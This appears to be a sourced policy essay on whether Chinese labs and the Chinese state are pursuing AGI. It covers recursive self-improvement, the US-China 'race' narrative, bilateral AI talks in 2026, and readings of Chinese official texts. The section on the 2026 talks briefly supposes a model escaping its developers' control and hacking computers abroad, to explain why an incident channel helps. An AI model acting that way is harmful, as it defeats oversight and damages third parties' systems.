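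Qian describes the Chinese loop as the larger of the two and far slower to close. An AI that rewrites its own code can test thousands of versions in parallel, while a robot has to pick up each cup in real time.

### Has anyone closed the physical loop?

Robotics researchers have begun to examine this directly. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, separate a robot that gets better from a robot that gets better at improving. Let x be what the robot has learned so far, D its experience in round t, and φ the procedure that trains it. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

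xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ, φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

The first equation describes ordinary learning, in which the training procedure turns experience into a more capable robot. If φ never changes, the learning isn't recursive, however long the robot practises. In the second equation, the system revises the training procedure itself and uses the new version in the next round. Only the first equation applies to a robot that drops cups and retrains on its failures. The second also applies if the robot works out that it has too few examples of cups slipping, changes how it collects data and keeps using the new method.

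By this definition, the loop Zhang Peng described is mostly ordinary learning, since the robot acts, gets a signal and updates its model. Wu's vision of AI upgrading its own training and architecture is recursive. People discussing "self-improvement" in China may therefore mean quite different things.

Han and colleagues propose four levels of evidence. At L0, a robot adapts during one task and then forgets. At L1, it keeps what it learned. At L2, it keeps a change to its own learning procedure. L3 requires showing that the new procedure works better than the old one when both start from the same robot, have the same budget, and are evaluated on independent tests.

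A second survey, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), found no physical system that had clearly passed such a test. It reports that robots do improve from experience and that some systems revise their own learning procedures, but none of the physical studies it reviewed isolated a gain that came from recursion. It also cites evidence that when robots collect extra data on their own, the gains are often modest, level off and sometimes reverse. Its comparison with software helps explain why progress is slow.

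| | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the result | Automatic tests and scores | Sensors, people or learned detectors, all of which can err |
| Cost of each attempt | Computing | Computing plus robot time, wear and supervision |
| Undoing a mistake | Often a matter of restoring a saved copy | Damage may be permanent |
| Stability of conditions | Tasks and tools change | Objects move and hardware drifts as well |

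The embodied route to AGI is therefore still a research programme. Software self-improvement has easier conditions in every row, which is some reason to expect it first, but that doesn't mean software alone would reach AGI.

### Self-improvement under other names

Qian thinks analysts who wait for Chinese laboratories to announce recursive self-improvement may miss it. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records AI agents using tools on real tasks and feeds the records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which Chinese peers widely regard as a commercial company with no AGI ambitions, said AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code.

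Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement. The institute wrote about agency and the adoption targets of the AI+ initiative, and MiniMax wrote about scaling up agents. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating code saves money whatever a company believes about AGI, and Chinese researchers have little reason to use American vocabulary.

These cases are weaker evidence than they might seem. A count of new architectures doesn't measure their quality, and people can still decide what to build when AI writes most of a company's code. Qian's explanation can also count against this view. If a company would automate its coding for purely commercial reasons, doing so is evidence of its capabilities but very little evidence of its convictions.

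Since then, Chinese researchers have become much more willing to use the words. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told an audience of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest AI trend of the coming year, according to Chow's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026). In July Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, announced a research programme in an internal letter, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). iFeng's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山* (2026) lists the programme's four parts as long tasks, autonomous systems of agents, "complete self-training" and safety governance.

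In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which maps five levels of self-improving AI (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). The paper has 35 authors, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

Tang gave a working example that month, reported in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (Lü, 2026). Z.ai had moved one of its models onto Chinese-made chips in two weeks and increased its throughput 3.2-fold, with an AI agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model doing most of the work. The team had automated the checks on the agent's results, so each finished task could also become training material for the agent's successor. Tang said full recursive self-improvement was still far off, but that a small loop was already running.

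Z.ai's example involved no robot and is much closer to the American loop than to the embodied one. The chip shortage may encourage this kind of work. Laboratories that can't buy enough American chips have to make Chinese ones run well, which takes a lot of specialised code that AI can help to write. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a Shenzhen institute's benchmark for AI-written code on Huawei chips, and expects it to help China "do its own form of RSI" (recursive self-improvement). By late 2026, the contrast between an American route through code and a Chinese route through robots already looked too simple.

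Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that he is "an outlier" in seeing Chinese companies as AGI-pilled. He points out that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, has AGI as a stated goal, alongside globalisation, and that other laboratories talk about recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. He says the companies expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of security and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), and plan to build on the solutions.

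Executives use earnings calls to impress investors, so those remarks are weak evidence by themselves. Commitments of money and staff are somewhat better evidence. DeepSeek planned to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). iFeng reported that Z.ai sold new shares worth about HK$31.4 billion in July and said it would spend the proceeds by the end of 2027. These plans suggest that the companies think they have little time, though fierce competition for customers could also explain the hurry.

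Chorzempa's claim is about companies, so it is also compatible with Matt Sheehan's view that China's political leaders don't think about AI in terms of AGI. Together, the two claims would come quite close to Qian's view. The companies may also mean something less dramatic by "AGI" than Americans do. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect human-level AI but not superintelligence.

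### Scarce chips and deployment first

Froman charges that Chinese doubts about large language models are self-serving. The same charge applies to the embodied route, because China is short of advanced chips but has an extensive supply chain for robots. Chan told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories talk about their limited computing power "all the time".

Qian raises this objection herself. Companies short of chips have an incentive to develop theories of AGI in which computing power won't be decisive soon and progress takes long enough for Chinese chips to improve. She suspects that the shortage, the official emphasis on deployment and sincere belief have developed together.

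Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI in the 1980s, and BIGAI opened in 2020, before the American chip controls of 2022. The chip shortage therefore didn't create the idea, though it may explain why so many people have taken it up. The route also doesn't fully avoid the shortage, because multimodal models and world models need chips too. Qian adds that the American theory is just as convenient for a country with abundant chips and less manufacturing. One of the theories could still be right even if both are rationalisations.

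Many Chinese experts, meanwhile, say that deployment comes first. Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, thinks that getting practical AI to everyone matters more to the country than the grand narrative of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China is interested in practical problems of development, while Americans are interested in philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. According to Qian, many Chinese AI governance researchers believe that the only Chinese laboratories pursuing AGI are DeepSeek and now perhaps Z.ai. That fits what Chan told Congress about the industry's priorities.

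This seriously weakens Jamestown's argument, which depends on China's leaders wanting AGI. It weakens Qian's less, because that argument requires only a determined minority of scientists and firms, and officials willing to let them try. The experts' testimony also has limits. When Gong says what matters more to China, he may be recommending a priority as much as describing one, and the belief that only two laboratories were pursuing AGI looked doubtful within months.

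### The Chinese models of 2026

The belief that Chinese laboratories weren't interested in AGI rested largely on their being behind. That belief became harder to sustain in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 soon after Z.ai's GLM 5.2. In the Beijing News report *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途*, Zhang (2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In blind tests, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

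K3 came close to the frontier but did not take the overall lead. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. An independent index ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and Sol.

American observers were alarmed. Aqib Zakaria said on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead, but that GLM 5.2 and then K3 showed this was an illusion. Diana Choyleva of the research firm Enodo Economics argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026) that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time, which is close to the two-pillar view.

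The models did weaken one argument for the first view, that China's laboratories had settled for cheap and useful systems. An expert quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) called K3 an "ambitious, even risky attempt" to escape that stereotype. The mood at Z.ai also changed. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reported that Tang Jie warned in January that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed" and recommended measuring how much intelligence a company gains from each unit of resources. By July he was launching a plan to reach AGI.

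Strong models are weaker evidence about how China would reach AGI, or who wants it to. K3 is a very large model like those American laboratories build, so it isn't evidence for the embodied route. Some of its strength may also come from American models and chips. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and that Chinese companies have obtained smuggled Nvidia chips. A company that relies on copying can be an excellent fast follower, as Chorzempa describes, without having its own path to AGI.

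K3 also revealed little about the Party's intentions. People's Daily's *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026), a Global Times editorial that the Party's main newspaper republished online, celebrated the model as a triumph for open-source AI and a distinct "Chinese approach". The Beijing News report did put China's "AGI journey" in its headline, but devoted much of its space to the industries already using Chinese models.

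## Third view: the race to AGI is a story that serves American firms

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the Wire China essay with Kristy Loke, thinks the story of an AGI race began as an American fiction and has benefited American companies. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* is about the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to turn a win into lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

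*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer statement of the argument, which begins with the point that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". According to this argument, China isn't trying to win the race that Americans describe, and the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. Talk of a Chinese rival, on this view, helps these companies justify progress at all costs and get policies that favour AI companies over the rest of society.

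This claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. It leaves room for ordinary competition between the two countries, and a story that began as fiction can later become true. Ó hÉigeartaigh sees China much as Chan does, but he also explains American behaviour by interest rather than conviction. That explanation needs separate evidence about who told the story and what they wanted at the time.

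The historian Niall Ferguson reverses this cause and effect. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he argues that the rivalry between the two states largely explains the rivalry between the companies, so only a US-China agreement could make it possible to control what he calls "mafia-like" competition among American firms. If he is right, Washington can't safely slow its companies until it has a deal with Beijing, whereas on Ó hÉigeartaigh's view it could start now, without one. Ferguson's argument seems doubtful as an explanation of what drives the firms, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for customers, researchers and investors if China had no AI industry. It may better explain why Washington has let them compete.

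### What the companies asked for

The most detailed history of the race story is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which the AI news outlet Transformer published in May 2026. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that its writer co-authored with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument.

The article also discloses its funding. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the author works, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It has funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology too, two research organisations that, by the article's account, seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about Chinese AI. Naming them counts in the article's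 favour. Still, many of its sharpest examples show companies fighting safety rules of the kind that people worried about catastrophe tend to want.

The history begins in 2017, with China's New Generation AI Development Plan. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He wanted billions of dollars in government funding so that OpenAI could keep pace, and he used China to present a private laboratory's budget as a matter of national defence. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgement of Altman's motives, but the claim itself looks wrong, since ChinaTalk could find no national AGI project in China eight years later.

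Other companies used competition with China to argue for their own interests without mentioning AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He had good reason to want to draw senators' attention away from the scandal. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on it. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that integrated new technology into warfare fastest would win. During the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale one worth $249 million. The warnings may have helped, but the Pentagon had its own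 reasons to buy AI, and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was already asking technology companies for help with it in 2019.

Wang's argument was about deployment, which is supposed to be China's concern and not America's. Much of this early history therefore shows companies using fear of China in general, and the race to AGI entered later. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) suggests that AGI added a reason for governments to let its developers help write the rules, because they become "strategic assets" once people see AGI as a possible tool of global dominance.

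In a 2021 report, the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body under Eric Schmidt with many members from industry, judged America unprepared compared with China. It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, which was more than any single company had requested. The report stayed influential partly because people who had worked on these questions for the commission and at think tanks later worked in the Biden White House. Schmidt now thinks AGI distracts American firms, so his worry about China evidently doesn't depend on a race to build it.

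The stronger story, that AGI was close and would give the winner permanent dominance, took hold in Washington during the Biden years. By 2024, companies were citing the race to oppose state legislation. California's bill SB 1047 would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The warning would be right only if testing delayed American companies by more than their lead and Chinese companies faced no similar delays. The second condition was already doubtful, because Baidu had waited months for a licence to release its chatbot in 2023.

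David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same assumption a few months later, when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He said that Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Trump had just revoked the order, which Lawfare describes as imposing basic safety reporting requirements. Lawfare describes the idea of a race with China as central to the administration's turn against regulation.

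OpenAI's submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invokes it in every proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. Data centres might well matter to competition with China, but it is harder to see why that competition should determine how authors are paid. Still, any company hoping to persuade this White House had good reason to talk about China, whatever its executives believed.

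By then, politicians needed little persuading. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said much the same. Altman, the witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The companies have since moved into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it stays independent of candidates). It raised more than $100 million to back candidates who support a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". That phrase makes voting for regulation look like siding with a foreign power. Meta has set up two super PACs of its own and funds the American Edge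 Project, whose advertisements about the race accompany a campaign against separate AI laws in each state.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the same habit, and says that since the mid-2010s people with an industry motive have been the main users of the arms-race idea, mostly to resist regulation. The record supports this claim for fights over regulation, but less well for military spending and chip controls, where defence officials and security scholars wanted similar policies and had no shares to protect.

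### Sincerity, truth and divided interests

Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns, and the founders of Anthropic did leave OpenAI because they were alarmed by how fast it was moving. Their departure is good evidence of what they believed about AI, but it doesn't show what they believed about China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks Washington to keep chips from Chinese laboratories, but the company has little to lose from such a restriction because it doesn't sell chips and competes with those laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read essay on the race and then started a fund that invests in chips and data centres, which either a believer or a promoter might do.

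*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the race story without questioning the sincerity of people who believe it. It reports that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. It acknowledges that some people think a race has already started, but argues that none has.

Self-serving claims can also be true. The commission's 2021 warning about Chinese progress has held up, as Kimi K3 shows, but Altman's reported claim about a Manhattan Project has not. It is now hard to dispute that China's laboratories are good and getting better. The claim that the Chinese state is directing them towards AGI in order to dominate the world is much stronger, and Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a fiction. Because both claims are often called "the race", a lobbyist can use evidence of the laboratories' progress to win an argument that depends on the state having that plan.

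American firms also disagree about export controls, which is a bigger problem for the third view. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls, while Anthropic supports them. If the race story served American firms as a group, they should agree on the most important policy it inspired.

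So the view doesn't hold if it means that the industry has a common plan. A weaker version can still hold, in which the race is an argument that anyone can use. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Nvidia can argue that America will win by selling chips to China, and Anthropic can argue that America will win by refusing to. A government can't use the race story to decide which of them is right, and that is probably part of why the story is popular.

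American officials have also kept describing a race with China while changing what it means to win. Under Biden, the goal was AGI. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and David Sacks has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Because the rival stayed the same while the goal changed, readers may suspect that people tell the story because it is useful to them. But the administration changed too, and the new officials may sincerely disagree with the old ones about what the contest is for.

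### How talk of a race could start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous because it could come true. If a Chinese official proposes requiring more safety testing, for example, colleagues can answer that Washington has announced a race for global dominance and will not wait. If the official loses that argument often enough, Beijing will spend more on frontier AI and less on safety. Americans will then cite that spending as proof that they were right about the race, and advocates of caution in Washington will lose the argument too.

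Some testimony suggests that this happens. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference in July 2025 when the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At one meeting, a Chinese participant remarked that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. Something similar happens in the United States. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers such as Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres.

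*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts a cautious version of this mechanism, in which China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. That seems a fair statement of the risk, but it is hard to show that this has already happened. One participant's remark in Shanghai is weak evidence about the Chinese government. Chinese laboratories did talk much more openly about AGI and self-improvement in 2026, but that may be because AI had improved a great deal and they had domestic rivals to beat. American actions may also matter more than American rhetoric, since a country that can't buy the best chips has reason to build its own whether or not anyone in Washington mentions a race.

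For race talk to work in this way, it would also have to convince Chinese officials that the winner takes everything. Chan finds that Chinese discussions mostly lack this idea, and officials who expect to copy a breakthrough within months can ignore a rival's boasting. The story becomes dangerous if they stop expecting that. *Qiushi*'s warning in November about an intelligence explosion may be an early sign that some in the Party are beginning to doubt they could catch up so quickly. But the warning is itself an argument for caution, and its publication in the Party's main theory journal shows that the cautious side can still make its case after nearly a decade of American race talk.

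### The talks of 2026

Race talk does not seem to make cooperation impossible. In the spring, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official discussions on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. At about the same time, Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

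China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping later made a state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which contain nearly the same commitments but name the dialogue differently. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued working groups that might stop a problem from escalating.

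A warning channel could be useful even to governments that distrust each other, because if a model escaped its developers' control and began breaking into computers abroad, the victims might otherwise take it for a deliberate attack. In October Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the rules still to be settled: which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a major risk. The post cited a person connected to the Chinese negotiating team, who said that time had been very short in September and that the next round, in November, would take up specifics. The post was optimistic and described both sides as willing.

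Bessent also sounded willing. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

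Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but other accounts focus on disagreement. In Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asks for the technology to stay under human control.

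The most definite result came from Bessent the next day. He says in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, that the presidents agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. That goes further than the understanding Joe Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's statement is one side's oral account, with no published text or means of checking compliance. The report does not mention a separate November session of the dialogue, the reporting rules or the exchange on testing.

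The talks are evidence against the strongest form of the self-fulfilling argument, since officials who constantly talk about winning still held them. They fit a weaker form better. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips, including those that Chinese users rent abroad. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily had already complained that Washington was preaching cooperation while restricting exports.

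Xi's appeals for safety are weak evidence by themselves that China isn't racing, because whoever is behind in a race also has reason to ask the leader to slow down. Commitments that bound Chinese companies would be better evidence. They could cover what developers must do before they release a system, which Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, said the two governments should discuss next. SB 1047 would have imposed duties of that kind. If Beijing accepted such duties for its own laboratories, American companies would find it harder to argue that safety testing at home gives China the lead.

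## What Chinese official texts say about AGI

Chinese leaders rarely explain in public what they expect AI to become, so writers on every side of the dispute rely on the wording of the same few documents. The wording matters because officials throughout China have to act on it.

### From a phrase to a programme

A phrase often starts at a Politburo meeting. The state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary, or readout, which may cover a whole subject in a dozen characters. Party newspapers explain the phrase, the State Council or a ministry builds a programme around it, and provinces and cities write their own versions.

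On 25 April 2025, a Politburo meeting on the economy called for faster work on the AI+ initiative, Xinhua reported. The State Council set out the full programme in August. Eleven months later, the Chongqing Municipal Government repeated one of the programme's targets in its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), promising that new AI devices, agents and similar applications will reach an adoption rate above 90% by 2030.

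Some Chinese official texts carry more authority than others. At a Politburo "study session", an outside expert leads a discussion, and the topic can show what the leaders consider important, according to CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. A five-year plan commits the government to more than a study session does. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that the Party approved the current plan's priorities in October 2025 and left the national legislature to work them into a detailed outline in March 2026. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, adds that a five-year plan's priorities usually affect who gets promoted. An opinion article in People's Daily is weaker evidence of policy, although officials may well read it for guidance.

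Ministries can also apply the leadership's terms to modest projects. After the Politburo used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023, the industry ministry invited projects under that heading to build data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025. ChinaTalk's Skeptic called this a rounding error beside American clusters. The ministry may have understood the term to mean something modest, or it may have had a small budget.

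### One term, two meanings

*Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, but *tongyong*, an ordinary word for something with many uses, is ambiguous to Chinese readers as well as translators. Yan Hongxiu, who writes on the philosophy of technology, says AI can be called "general" either because it works outside a single specialised field or because it resembles human intelligence. Today's chatbots easily meet the first standard, but people still argue about whether any machine meets the second. Liu Yongmou complains that technical writing on the subject has no consistent definition or measure, and urges Chinese policymakers to examine the competing ways of talking about it.

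Chinese institutions use the term in both senses. In a Global Times forum, *通用AI元年已过,落地应用如何破局?* by Li, Li and Zhang discusses how businesses can apply AI. The newspaper's introduction calls 2023 the first year of *tongyong rengong zhineng* because large models had arrived, so in that sense China already has it. BIGAI, the Beijing institute that Song-Chun Zhu founded, uses the term for something closer to a person. Its brochure describes Tongtong, a virtual little girl released in 2024, as the world's first 通用智能人, literally a "general intelligent person", and mentions that Beijing's city government put the project in its annual work report.

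The English term is somewhat vague in the same way. As the LessWrong post points out, a machine could fit the words "artificial general intelligence" without being better than people at everything.

### The plan of 2017

The New Generation AI Development Plan uses the Chinese term for AGI in a call for research on 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. The Jamestown Foundation translates this as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and concludes that the Party's idea of the AI frontier has always included AGI. Chan finds the term only once in the plan, in passing. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heide also finds that the plan and later documents rarely mention general systems.

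Later in the same article, Jamestown contradicts itself by claiming that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" 通用人工智能 by name. The claim is wrong, because those six characters are in the phrase Jamestown quoted from the 2017 plan. The error matters because Jamestown's history depends on both versions, using the term's presence in the plan to show that the ambition is old and its supposed absence to show that the ambition has grown.

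The phrase shows only that the drafters knew the term and used it for a topic in basic research, without promising to build anything. The grammar arguably also allows "general" to describe the mathematical models instead of the intelligence, in which case the drafters were asking for widely applicable mathematics. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of what China's leaders wanted in 2017.

### The Politburo sentence of 2023

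In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo resolved to 重视通用人工智能发展, or "attach importance to the development of" *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In the same sentence, it called for an environment that encourages innovation and for attention to risks. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as AGI and described it as a more powerful version of current AI. Most Americans mean a good deal more than that by AGI.

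The 2023 meeting was about the economy, according to Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023). Chan and a newsletter article, AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, both describe it as a study session on AI, but the Politburo held no study sessions on AI between 2018 and 2025. China's leaders may have discussed AGI at length in private, but the public readout of the 2023 meeting contains one sentence about it.

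ChinaTalk's Believer argued that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so leaders who chose the term must at least have discussed human-level intelligence. The Skeptic thought the leaders probably had chatbots in mind. Some Chinese readers did not choose between these interpretations. In a research note from the day of the meeting, a Chinese brokerage defined AGI as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work, and recommended seven industries to investors, including smart cars, household appliances and care for the elderly.

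A couple of months later, People's Daily published an article whose title, *重视通用人工智能发展*, repeated the Politburo's words. The Skeptic and Chan both cite this article as evidence that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. It does contrast *tongyong* AI with specialised AI, which can only do particular tasks, but the passage that Chan reproduces also describes *tongyong* AI as 又称强人工智能, "also known as strong AI".

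"Strong AI" usually refers to a machine with human-like understanding, as opposed to "weak AI", which only performs tasks. The article then describes general AI as able to generalise 像人一样, "like a person". Its example is a system that combines text, images and speech, recalls related experience when it meets an unfamiliar task, and solves the problem creatively. This is considerably more than software with several functions, but less than the AGI of American debate, because the passage doesn't mention superhuman ability, machines that improve themselves or an advantage for the country that builds AGI first.

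The article therefore can't show that Beijing meant only general-purpose AI, and people who cite it for that purpose leave out a clause that weakens their case. It does support the Skeptic's weaker claim that the Party press explained the term without urgency. According to the Skeptic, the article described the technology as in its "early stages".

Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi, used the same vocabulary in February 2025. He wrote in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that AI was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", and called it a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. If "strong AI" meant the same thing as in the 2023 article, Gao was saying that the move towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* had begun. This is some of the Believer's best textual evidence, though Gao is a scientist with a laboratory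 to fund and wasn't announcing policy.

### Beijing's city government

In May 2023 the Beijing city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Jamestown sees them as the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as an achievable goal. Chan translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI" and finds that the city uses it almost interchangeably with "AI" in a document mostly about computing power, data, models and applications.

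Both descriptions have some support in the text. The city's promise to "explore new paths" (探索…新路径) to *tongyong rengong zhineng* is hard to read as a reference to existing chatbots, since these are already on sale. But the measures list uses in medicine, finance, self-driving cars and city administration, which existing models could serve. The drafters seem to have put a research programme and an industrial programme under one heading. Heide adds that policymakers saw a shortage of computing power as a major obstacle.

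The governments of Anhui and Guangdong also used the term when they announced their own programmes. ChinaTalk's two debaters disagreed about these programmes in much the same way. The Believer pointed to research on causal reasoning, while the Skeptic pointed to healthcare and government services.

### Xi's study session of 2025

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held an economic meeting that called for faster work on AI+ and a study session on AI, where Professor Zheng Nanning gave a briefing. Xi Jinping's speech at the study session has been cited as evidence for opposite conclusions.

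The readout's headline used the slogan 突出应用导向, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translates as "prioritize application-oriented development". Chan notes that Xi did not mention AGI. Jamestown emphasizes another phrase from the speech, 占领先机、赢得优势, "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". It argues that Xi gave equal weight to frontier breakthroughs and deployment, and so quietly endorsed AGI.

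In the Chinese readout, Xi said that to win the advantage in AI, China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He admitted that the country still had weaknesses in these areas, and called for concentrated efforts on advanced chips and basic software. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* also identifies superiority in AI and domestic chips as main themes, along with AI for scientific research and new laws to manage risks.

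A reader who sees only the headline will miss how much Xi cared about research. But "equal weight" still seems generous, since the headline mentions application but not basic theory. The breakthroughs Xi named would be useful to almost any AI industry.

### What the AI+ targets measure

Jamestown's executive summary says the State Council's AI+ document of August 2025 added "AGI-linked targets" to national planning. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the initiative. Both statements can be accurate because "AGI-linked" is Jamestown's own description.

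The State Council's text sets targets for the adoption rate of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications: above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of what the State Council calls an intelligent economy and society. The passage that sets these targets does not contain *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI.

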